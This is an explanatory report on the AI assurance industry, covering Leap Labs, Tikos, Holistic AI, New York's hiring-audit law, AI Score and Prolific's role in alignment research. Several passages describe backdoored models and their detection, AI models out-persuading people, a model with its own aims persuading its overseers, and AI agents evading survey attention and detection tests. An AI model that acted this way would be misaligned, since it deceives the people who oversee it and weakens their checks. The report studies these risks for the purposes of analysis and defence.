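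Leap Laboratories' *Disco*, a 2026 listing, describes the company's current product as software that tests each pattern on held-out data and corrects for the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted patterns that are false. In the example, a 5% limit on that rate would leave two or three false patterns alongside the 50 real ones.

Another reader's objection in *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence* is harder to answer. To learn about the world this way, a scientist has to assume that the explanation is true of the model and that the model is true of the world. A pattern can hold in new data without being causal. People who eat more vitamin E, for example, may hear better only because they have quieter jobs. The reader suggested adding invented variables that correlate with the target but can't affect it, and checking whether the software reports them as important.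 This test has a known right answer, which customers for the 2023 engine usually lacked.

### Why Leap changed direction

The company does not appear to have explained publicly why it stopped developing the original engine as its main product. In the May 2025 post, Rumbelow justified the new one by saying that she considers faster scientific discovery the real promise of AI and finds it more interesting to ask how a successful cancer model works than merely to use it. She traces the approach to Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who proposed something similar in 2015.

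Leap's interest in science dated back to its 2023 founding announcement, which called scientific progress an "important side quest". In the comments under *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup*, a reader suspected "safety washing" and knew of few cases in which interpretability had taught anyone much about a subject. Rumbelow replied with three examples, including her own paper on immune cells, and said Leap would do this kind of work only with specialised systems. This early interest makes the science business look less like a retreat.

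Still, too few people may have wanted to buy explanations. After more than a year, the engine covered only image classifiers and Leap had named no major customers for it. The audits the founders were counting on may not have created much demand, since a company can often pass one by showing test results and records, without explaining what its model has learned.

But Leap left a small market for one that was not yet paying. About a year after Leap began to describe itself as a science company, AI Conference's 2025 page on it, an entry in a start-up contest, listed two discoveries, 11 scientific collaborations and negotiations for a first industry pilot. Leap planned to start with agriculture and materials, then use agriculture as a way into pharmaceuticals. Its pitch was that research teams lose trillions of dollars by not fully exploring their data. Investors could more easily imagine a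 huge business in that than in explaining image classifiers.

The most likely account combines the two. Rumbelow's research had always had a scientific use, and weak demand for explanations gave Leap a reason to put that use first. This is a version of the drift view in which the company follows the customers it hopes to have rather than those it has.

By 2026 Leap was selling the software, now called Disco, for use by programmers and by AI agents, which can connect to it directly. The listing advertises it as faster and cheaper than asking an agent to do the analysis, so Disco competes with general-purpose AI as well as statisticians. Rumbelow has continued to write about the original problem of finding features inside language models.

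### Tikos and explanations as a security check

Tikos Technologies, a British start-up, still sells a form of interpretability as assurance. It offers its platform to defence organisations, financial companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* describes the platform as tracing "neural activation paths", the routes by which an input affects units inside a model, to detect vulnerabilities, false answers and possible misuse.

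A bank might buy a fraud detector in which someone has hidden a backdoor that makes it approve any payment with a certain reference number. Tests are unlikely to include that number. But a payment that triggers the backdoor may activate different units in the model from an ordinary approved payment, and software that has recorded the usual pattern could flag the difference. This method requires access to the model's internals, and it may also flag payments that are merely unusual.

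Tikos's customers have a clearer reason to buy than Leap's did, because Tikos uses explanations of a model to answer a security question. A bank cares whether a supplier's model contains a backdoor, but it may not care what a typical fraudulent payment looks like to its own model.

There is little evidence of sales here too. Plexal named Tikos in a group of companies chosen by the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership between government, business and universities. The government and Cisco sponsor the programme, so it shows official interest in the technology more than private demand. In the United States, Guide Labs has instead built a language model designed to be interpretable from the start. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced it in June as an invitation-only research preview.

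Tikos works on a problem closer to frontier safety than Leap's current one. A model with a backdoor behaves well until a trigger appears, much as a scheming model might behave well until an opportunity arises, so a published method that reliably detected backdoors could help researchers look for scheming. Disco mostly analyses small models trained on tables of data. In three of Leap's five benchmark comparisons, its best model was a collection of decision trees, which has little in common internally with a frontier language model.

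## Holistic AI and the market for compliance software

Leap Labs hoped that audits would create demand for explanations of what models have learned. Holistic AI sells things an auditor is more likely to ask for, such as a list of an organisation's AI systems, test results for each one and a record of how the organisation responded to the results. Customers who buy these because a law requires them have little reason to test for anything the law leaves out, unless they also fear a failure.

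### From University College London to California

Holistic AI began at University College London, where researchers Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim wanted to tackle what they saw as extraordinary risks in AI. They founded the company in 2020 and are now its joint chief executives. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists its headquarters as being in California and reports that the company names Unilever, Siemens and Starling Bank as users.

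*Holistic AI Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, lists offices in Palo Alto and London. The OECD does not vet the tools in the catalogue, and the entry gives no examples of customers using the platform, so it is useful mainly as a description of what the company offers.

### One hiring tool on the platform

Imagine a retailer with offices in London, Berlin and New York. Its recruiters use a tool that reads CVs and picks applicants for interview. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Building trust in AI* (2026) and the OECD entry describe the main functions of Holistic AI's platform, which would deal with the tool roughly as follows:

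1. **Discovery.** The platform searches for AI in use across the company, including bought software and AI features inside other products. Head office may not know about the hiring tool if recruiters simply switched on a new feature in software they already had.
2. **Inventory.** The tool goes on a single list of the retailer's AI systems. Its entry might give the supplier, the person responsible and the countries where applicants live.
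3. **Risk score.** The platform assesses matters such as fairness, reliability, transparency and privacy, and produces a score that helps the retailer decide which systems need attention first.
4. **Tests.** The retailer or Holistic AI checks how the tool behaves.
5. **Mapping to laws.** The platform sorts systems by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act and shows them on a red, amber and green dashboard. It can also compare the retailer's procedures with standards such as the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
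6. **Repair and report.** The platform suggests ways to reduce the risks and produces reports for managers and regulators.
7. **Monitoring.** It keeps checking for changes in behaviour, falling performance and breaches of policy.

The tests cover five criteria from a 2021 paper by Koshiyama and colleagues. The examples here are for the hiring tool.

| Criterion | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bias | The tool picks women less often than equally qualified men |
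| Efficacy | It picks applicants who turn out to be unsuitable |
| Robustness | An applicant hides text in a CV that tricks the tool into a high rating |
| Privacy | It reveals one applicant's details to another |
| Explainability | Recruiters cannot tell why it rejected somebody |

Improving a system on one criterion can make it worse on another. Removing postcodes from CVs might reduce ethnic bias but make the tool worse at finding people who live close enough to work an early shift. The retailer needs to know applicants' ethnicity to measure ethnic bias, and storing that information creates a privacy risk. Holistic AI says its platform helps customers weigh these trade-offs.

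A single risk score can hide differences between criteria. Suppose a platform scores five criteria from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk), and a hiring tool gets 5 for bias and 1 for the other four. The average is 1.8, which looks safe. A platform that reports the highest score instead would give the tool a 5. Customers therefore need to know how a platform combines its scores before they rely on its dashboard.

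Monitoring matters because suppliers change their products. If a tool passes its tests in January and the supplier updates the model in March, the January results may no longer apply. An annual audit could miss the change for ten months.

A retailer that rents a hiring tool has probably never seen the tool's training data, but it knows who applied and whom the tool picked, which is enough for the kind of audit New York requires.

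### How a New York bias audit works

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, this made the city the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must put a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

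The auditor compares selection rates, which are the shares of each group that the tool picks. The impact ratio for a group is:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply for the retailer's New York jobs.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
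| Women | 80 | 24 | 30% | 0.75 |

The retailer would have to publish the 0.75 ratio, but it could go on using the tool, because the law sets no pass mark. American employers often use 0.8 as a guide, following the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines on discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring process needs a closer look but does not prove discrimination, and a higher ratio does not rule it out.

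With so few applicants, changing two decisions is enough to move the ratio across the threshold. If the tool had picked 26 women, their selection rate would be 32.5% and the ratio 0.81. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap as large as the original one about one time in six. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, chance would almost never do so. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the number of applicants, which the summary must also include.

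The audit must compare sexes, ethnic groups and combinations of the two. Comparing combinations can reveal a problem that does not show up in the broader groups. In the example in the city's rules, women's impact ratio is 0.979 and every ethnic group scores at least 0.84. But the tool picked only 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, so their ratio is 0.789, the only one below 0.8. If it had picked one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

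The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for tiny groups are unstable. The 17 women are less than 1% of the applicants in the city's example. An auditor could therefore omit their ratio, the only one below 0.8, and still follow the rules.

For tools that give each applicant a score, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the retailer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. Researchers at Holistic AI criticised this measure in a 2023 paper because it doesn't capture differences elsewhere in the range of scores, and they proposed alternatives.

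### What the New York law achieved

The law seems to have produced few public audits. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. Their search and the researchers' later checks turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar figure of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

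These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer may use no automated tool or may decide that its tool is not covered. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and two other factors 30% each, but not if it gives an interview 40% and the same tool's score 30%.

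The study's title refers to the problem that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Suppose 40 out of 100 audits find a low ratio. If employers publish only one of those and 20 of the others, the published failure rate will be about 5%.

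Employers have a financial reason to buy the audit the law requires and then illegally withhold the results. Fines can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Public reports therefore understate audit companies' sales.

One of the published reports, Holistic AI's audit of the property company Lendlease, gave no impact ratios for ethnic groups. Across all the reports, employers used the 2% rule to leave out a fifth of the impact ratios.

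Enforcement was weak too. New York State's Comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

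Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer. They also explain that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. An employer that published nothing was therefore less likely to attract the department's attention than one that had tried to comply.

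The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and conduct more thorough reviews. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to look for violations without relying on complaints.

That may be changing under Sam Levine, the department's commissioner since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and a new division for complicated investigations that rely on data. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, which is the first thing a governance platform does. WilmerHale and DLA Piper sell legal advice and Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so all of them benefit when employers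 expect stricter enforcement. The department also has to divide its time between hiring tools, pricing and subscriptions.

### Europe's delay and Britain's missing law

The EU's AI Act covers far more than bias. It classifies AI used in areas such as recruitment, education and credit assessment as high-risk, and requires suppliers to manage risks, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight. Companies that use these systems also have duties, so the retailer's Berlin office would have much more to do than produce an annual table of ratios.

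Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

| Type of high-risk system | New date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 December 2027 | The retailer's hiring tool |
| Part of a product covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 | AI in a medical device |

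The EU delayed the duties because the technical standards, official guidelines and procedures for checking conformity were not ready, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Compliance software is also less useful without them. A platform can list the Act's requirements, but until the standards exist, it cannot show a customer exactly which tests will satisfy them.

Some of the Act still applies. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that national authorities received their enforcement powers in August 2026, and that companies must still take measures to help staff understand the AI they use. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause.

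The amendment may even make bias testing easier. It widens the legal grounds on which companies can process personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Auditors need to know applicants' ethnicity to calculate a ratio for each ethnic group, so they can be unable to run the test if it is unclear whether they may use that data.

The delay probably moves some sales from 2026 to 2027. A company that wanted a platform in place by August 2026 can now wait more than a year, although a large one may need that long to find all its AI systems. The delay is also a good test of the drift view. If customers buy mainly to comply, sales of governance platforms in Europe should have slowed after July 2026 and should pick up during 2027. Holistic AI does not appear to have published sales figures that would show whether sales slowed.

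Britain has no general AI law. Existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, and an employer whose hiring tool discriminates can break equality law. But no British law requires employers to have their hiring tools independently audited each year.

In 2024 the government planned binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, as DSIT noted in its market study. By December 2026 these requirements had not become law. They could have created demand for tests of frontier models. The laws that have so far led organisations to buy compliance software mostly concern decisions about individuals, so they create demand for bias tests and records.

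### Why British firms buy assurance

Foreign law affects British demand anyway. A DRCF study cited by DSIT found that more British customers were looking to the EU's AI Act and New York's law when they sought assurance. The imagined retailer would have to consider both laws because it hires in Berlin and New York. A London company with no foreign business would have less reason to consider them.

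DSIT's economic analysis found that most customers buy assurance to protect their reputation. None of the three views predicts exactly this motive. It partly fits the funding view, because a company that fears a scandal has a reason to find faults before the public does. It also fits the drift view, because a certificate might protect a company's reputation for less money than a thorough test.

Certification may help companies win public trust. Participants in DSIT's focus groups did not always want to know how assurance works. When judging whether to trust a technology, they looked for familiar brands, recommendations and quality marks. They also said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with profits at stake, which gives outside companies a selling point.

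Reputation gives businesses the most reason to prevent harms that people can trace to them. A newspaper can name a retailer whose hiring tool rejects women. But if a frontier model hides its aims from its developer, few people will blame a retailer that uses it to write advertisements, so the retailer has little reason to pay for research on that problem, however much it values its reputation.

The survey of 1,347 business leaders shows which kinds of assurance they already know.

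| Method | Share of leaders familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audits | 94% |
| Bias audits | 62% |
| Conformity assessments | 61% |
| Model cards, which describe a model and its limits | 37% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |

Holistic AI can describe much of its platform in terms that nearly every buyer recognises, while Mindgard first has to explain red-teaming to most of the same people. This helps explain why a start-up might lead with compliance even if its founders care more about something else. Familiarity with a term does not show how much buyers spend, however, and a business leader may recognise "risk assessment" from fire safety without knowing how to assess an AI system.

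DSIT's 30 interviews also suggest that buyers extend procedures they already have. People who worked on self-driving vehicles knew about performance testing because their industry already tests vehicles for safety. Those in finance preferred to talk about risk management and governance, and those in recruitment about "ethical AI", perhaps because they worry about discrimination.

Many were also unsure what the rules required. Only 44% of those surveyed felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations, and 43% of firms said they had a limited understanding of both the British approach and those of other countries. This uncertainty can help companies that sell compliance software, but it can also lead customers to delay buying until the rules are clearer.

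### Insurance as another reason to buy

Insurance could create demand for compliance software without a new law. Holistic AI has developed a version of its platform for insurers, partly with public grants. This version is meant to help insurers manage their own AI and quantify AI risks, with what Innovate UK Business Connect calls "pathways to insurance".

Suppose a hiring tool has a 2% chance each year of causing a £500,000 discrimination claim. The expected cost is £10,000 a year, and an insurer would charge more than that to cover its expenses and make a profit. If tests and repairs cut the chance to 1%, the expected cost falls to £5,000. The insurer could lower the price by up to about £5,000 without losing money, so the customer has a reason to pay for the tests.

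An insurer has a strong interest in accurate results because it pays the claims if a platform scores a dangerous system as safe. An employer that needs an audit only to satisfy a rule may prefer a flattering score. Insurance is therefore one of the more promising ways to create a market that rewards finding faults.

The 2% is hard to estimate because rare failures leave few records. Insurers can learn from millions of car accidents, but they have seen few claims caused by AI hiring tools and none from a catastrophe involving a frontier model. Innovate UK Business Connect reports that the platform is well placed for sale, but its case study names no insurer that has bought it.

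### What Holistic AI's research adds

Besides selling record-keeping software, Holistic AI publishes an open-source library for measuring and reducing bias, which developers can use without becoming customers. Its researchers' criticism of the New York measure was also useful to people outside the company, including rival auditors.

The company's product for language models, Safeguard, tests a model for bias, false statements, leaks of personal information and offensive language, using both academic datasets and the company's own. The company's staff also attack the model with jailbreaks, and human reviewers check whether its answers are accurate and appropriate. The retailer might use these methods if it replaced its CV tool with a chatbot that interviews applicants.

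Holistic AI also offers fine-tuning, which means training a model further to make it safer or more helpful. This can fix faults found in testing, but under New York's rules, an auditor who helped to develop a hiring tool is not independent. If Holistic AI fine-tuned the interviewing chatbot, the retailer would need someone else to audit it.

The library and the paper on New York's measure are open, and at least part of the work is new, but they concern ordinary harms such as unfair hiring, so they do not count as frontier safety research. The tests of language models come closer, because a customer's chatbot may run on a frontier model, and a new jailbreak could work against that model's other safeguards. But when Holistic AI runs known tests on a customer's model and gives the results only to that customer, the work is applied testing.

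The research also reflects the market, which is consistent with the drift view. A law covers bias in hiring, a formula measures it, and customers need the result by a deadline, so a better formula is commercially useful to the company. No law creates a similar reason to measure whether a model is scheming.

### AI Score and the supervision of agents

AI Score, a newer London company, sells governance software that focuses more on what AI is currently doing. Alex Harland and Benita Tibb founded the company, which raised new investment in September 2026. According to Tech.eu, its platform tracks how a business uses generative AI and agents, and offers guidance, guardrails and safety controls as the business introduces new agents. Managers and board members can see what the agents are doing.

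If the retailer replaced its hiring tool with an agent that reads CVs, writes to applicants and books interviews, an annual bias audit would still help to show whether the agent picks people fairly. The audit would not stop the agent from emailing one applicant's medical history to another, but a live control could if it recognised the information and blocked the message.

Holistic AI also monitors systems and looks for AI that head office does not know about, so the two companies' products overlap. AI Score also competes with Geordie AI and Secure Agentics, but puts more emphasis on informing managers. It provides a compliance service when its records help a business show that it followed its own policy, and applied security when its guardrails stop a harmful action.

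Investors funded AI Score about two months after the EU postponed its high-risk duties, evidently expecting businesses to want control over their agents before the law required it. This is some evidence that compliance deadlines don't drive the whole market, though it reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' purchases.

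## Prolific and the supply of human participants for alignment research

Prolific's customers want participants for their studies, some of which concern the safety of advanced AI, whereas Holistic AI's customers mostly want evidence about their own systems. A company that does little safety research itself could still advance the field by supplying participants, if the same experiments would be slower, more expensive or worse without it.

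### From an Oxford side project to AI developers

While working on a doctorate in genomics at Oxford, Phelim Bradley noticed that social scientists there struggled to find enough people for their surveys and to reach the same people again for follow-up questions. He founded Prolific in 2014 as a side project, according to Times Higher Education's *The Oxford student side hustle reshaping social science research* (2023), and the first version took three months to build. Researchers in Europe and the United States often drew all their participants from rich, educated Western societies, and sometimes from their own students. Prolific offered a wider range of people at a price a doctoral student could afford.

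The company became profitable in 2020. BusinessCloud reported that when it raised £25 million in 2023 to expand its work on AI, it had more than 120,000 active participants and over half its customers were in the United States. Its customers already included Google and Meta. Bradley told Times Higher Education that Prolific had also helped to fine-tune a mental health chatbot to make it safe for different kinds of users.

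Prolific did not need a very different product to move into AI. A psychologist asking 500 people which of two faces looks more trustworthy needs much the same service as a developer asking them which of two chatbot answers is better.

### Recruitment, screening and pay

A researcher builds a study with any online tool, gives Prolific the link, chooses who may take part and sets the pay. Prolific offers the study to people who qualify. The researcher then approves or rejects each submission, and researchers running later studies can screen participants by their approval rates.

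The screening can be strict. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, accepted only native English speakers who had approval rates above 99% and had completed at least 200 earlier studies. Of the 188 people who finished, eight failed attention checks, questions that anyone reading carefully should get right. Such screening favours careful participants, but also people who answer surveys very often.

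Customers pay the participants and also pay Prolific a fee. If the fee were a third of the pay, for example, a study that gave 1,000 people £3 each would cost £4,000.

In 2023 the minimum pay was £6 an hour. Recent studies have mostly paid more:

- The researchers behind *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) paid £6 an hour plus a bonus, or £8.95 an hour on average.
- *Is That Clear?* paid £3 for a study that typically took 17 minutes, or about £10.60 an hour.
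- Students who tested AI feedback for *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) received $14 for about an hour, which Prolific's guidance rates as "excellent".

All of these are below Britain's minimum wage for employees aged 21 and over, which has been £12.71 an hour since April 2026. Participants are not Prolific's employees, so the minimum does not apply to them. Low pay is also a problem for researchers, because it gives participants more reason to hurry or to let a chatbot answer.

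### Turning choices into scores

Alignment researchers need human participants for three main purposes. Participants choose between answers, and their choices serve as training data. They do the same tasks as an AI, whose scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline. They also take part in experiments on how people behave when an AI tries to persuade them or when they have to check its work.

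To train a chatbot on human choices, a developer shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits those choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then:

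chance that a person prefers A to B = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Only the difference between the scores matters.

| Score difference (rA − rB) | Chance that a person prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B by 0.2 and B beats C by 0.2, then A should beat C by 0.4, so about 60% of people should prefer A to C.

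A 55% preference is easy to mistake for chance in a small study. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n people is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 55% of 1,000 people prefer answer A, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the true share probably lies between 52% and 58%, which puts A ahead. With the same result in a subgroup of 100 people, the margin is about 10 points. The true share could then be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the researcher cannot tell which answer the subgroup prefers. A researcher would need about 22,000 people to get a 3-point margin in each of 22 separate groups.

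An average can hide disagreement between subgroups. If 80% of younger people and 30% of older people prefer answer A, and the sample contains equal numbers of each, the overall figure is 55%. A chatbot trained to follow that overall preference would give most older people the answer they like less.

### PRISM and HUMAINE

PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links preferences about AI answers to the people who hold them. The researchers used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people from 75 countries, who described their backgrounds and values and then rated answers from 21 language models. Other researchers can use the data to study whose preferences a model satisfies.

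Prolific's staff later ran a much larger evaluation, HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chose the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on each of four qualities. An AI monitor warned people who made little effort, and the researchers removed those who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

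The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each. Because 28 models make 378 possible pairs, each group supplied an average of only five to seven comparisons per pair. The researchers therefore pooled all the data. They used an extended Bradley-Terry formula that allows for ties to give each model a general score and adjust it for each group, then weighted the results to match the census.

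Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, though it ranked only 13th on a well-known set of technical tests. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

The result most relevant to safety is weak because participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations, which were often about health, sport or cooking, seldom tested a model's safety. They recommend scenarios designed to test it.

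HUMAINE is new, and Prolific has released its data and software, but it measures people's preferences more than the risk of severe harm. Its main lesson, that developers should consult carefully chosen samples of people, also supports Prolific's sales pitch.

### Can AI persuade people?

The government's AISI has used Prolific for several large experiments on persuasion. The largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, talked to one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. Most of the models had instructions to persuade them. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group.

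Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Instructing them to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, while tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. But the claims also became less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

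The researchers also built a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. They trained it on 56,283 of the conversations and used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Someone with little computing power could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot.

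In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults recruited through Prolific talked to AI models about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Safety tests that measure only opinions could therefore miss a model that is good at getting people to act.

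*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) drew on 18,978 conversations that 6,923 Prolific participants held with AI models or human persuaders. AI beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. When canvassers and an AI model each tried to raise money for Save the Children, the AI's effect on donations was about three times as large. The advantage in changing opinions disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters.

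In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, a kind of follow-up that Oxford's social scientists had found very hard before Prolific. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

This work is relevant to frontier safety because a model with its own aims could try to persuade the people who are supposed to check it. It also concerns ordinary political influence, a more immediate problem that can arise even when a model follows instructions.

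### Can people catch an AI's mistakes?

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied how AI behaviour is checked. They assembled 3,957 questions, including whether a model was being deceptive and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people in Prolific's pool for AI tasks. They treated the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

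People got 62.5% right and a Claude Sonnet model got 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%. The researchers then showed people three possible answers from the model, each with a short reason.

| Questions | People alone | People shown the AI's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI got right | 76% | 84% |
| The AI got wrong | 37% | 21% |
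| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The overall score hardly changed, but people caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main reason to have a person check its work. Shi and colleagues treat this as an observational comparison, so the suggestions may not explain the whole difference. The study still counts as frontier safety research because it is new, public and concerned with keeping capable models under control. It needed hundreds of people who had no stake in the answer, and Prolific could supply them.

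### Are the participants human?

All of these results depend on people giving their own answers. If a participant asks a chatbot which response is better, the developer trains a model on the chatbot's choice instead of a person's. In a study of oversight, judgement recorded as human might come from the same kind of system the participant is supposed to check.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (*PNAS*, 2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that AI is in principle a real threat to online surveys. Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys coherently and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

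Prolific's defenders replied that an agent that can pass a survey's checks cannot necessarily get into a well-run participant pool. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguished a person who uses a chatbot for help, a person who gives an agent the link to a survey, and an agent that joins a platform and keeps up an account without human involvement. The last would have to get past checks on identity, devices and behaviour over time, and Westwood had not tested whether it could. They also complained that Westwood withheld the agent's code. *PNAS* rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

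Prolific also paid for a study of 13 survey companies. Its detection software flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them, and about 16% of 400 responses from the other, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In an earlier trial, the software caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. Those 125 surveys came from five AI systems, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the software detects others. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the software because Prolific has not released it to them. Prolific's side had made much the same complaint about the agent.

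The best evidence comes from researchers who did not rely on Prolific's software. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that best distinguished the two groups. One was based on typing patterns, another used questions that an AI can answer but hardly any person can, and two used instructions hidden in transparent text that only a machine would read.

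| Source of responses | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific did best of the seven platforms, and the gap between its participants and the people tested in person could be due to chance. But with only 200 responses, Prolific's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

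Differences of this size can change a result. Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A, and AI agents always choose it. If 6% of the responses come from agents, the study will report 57.7%. If 41% do, it will report 73%, and the score difference will appear to be about 1.0 instead of 0.2. Recruiting more participants from the same source would shrink the margin of error without correcting this bias.

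One expert who knew all the tests in advance still built an agent that evaded them every time, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. This makes fraud with such agents unprofitable for now, although they may become cheaper to run.

People who use a chatbot for part of a study are harder to catch. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Copying a question does not prove that someone used a chatbot, but many of the answers read as if a chatbot had written them. Researchers can reduce the problem by disabling copying and pasting, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their contest between AI and human persuaders.

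### Who is missing from the pool

Even honest participants may not represent the public. Suppose people over 55 make up 15% of a sample but 40% of the population. If 40% of them prefer answer A, compared with 60% of younger people, then 57% of the sample will prefer A. Weighting each age group by its share of the population corrects this to 52%.

Weighting cannot correct for differences within a group. Older people who sign up for online studies may like technology more than those who don't. Half the participants in *Is That Clear?* used generative AI every day, which may make them better than other people at spotting a chatbot's errors, or more inclined to trust it. The persuasion experiments have a similar weakness, because everyone in them had agreed to talk to a stranger or a machine for money.

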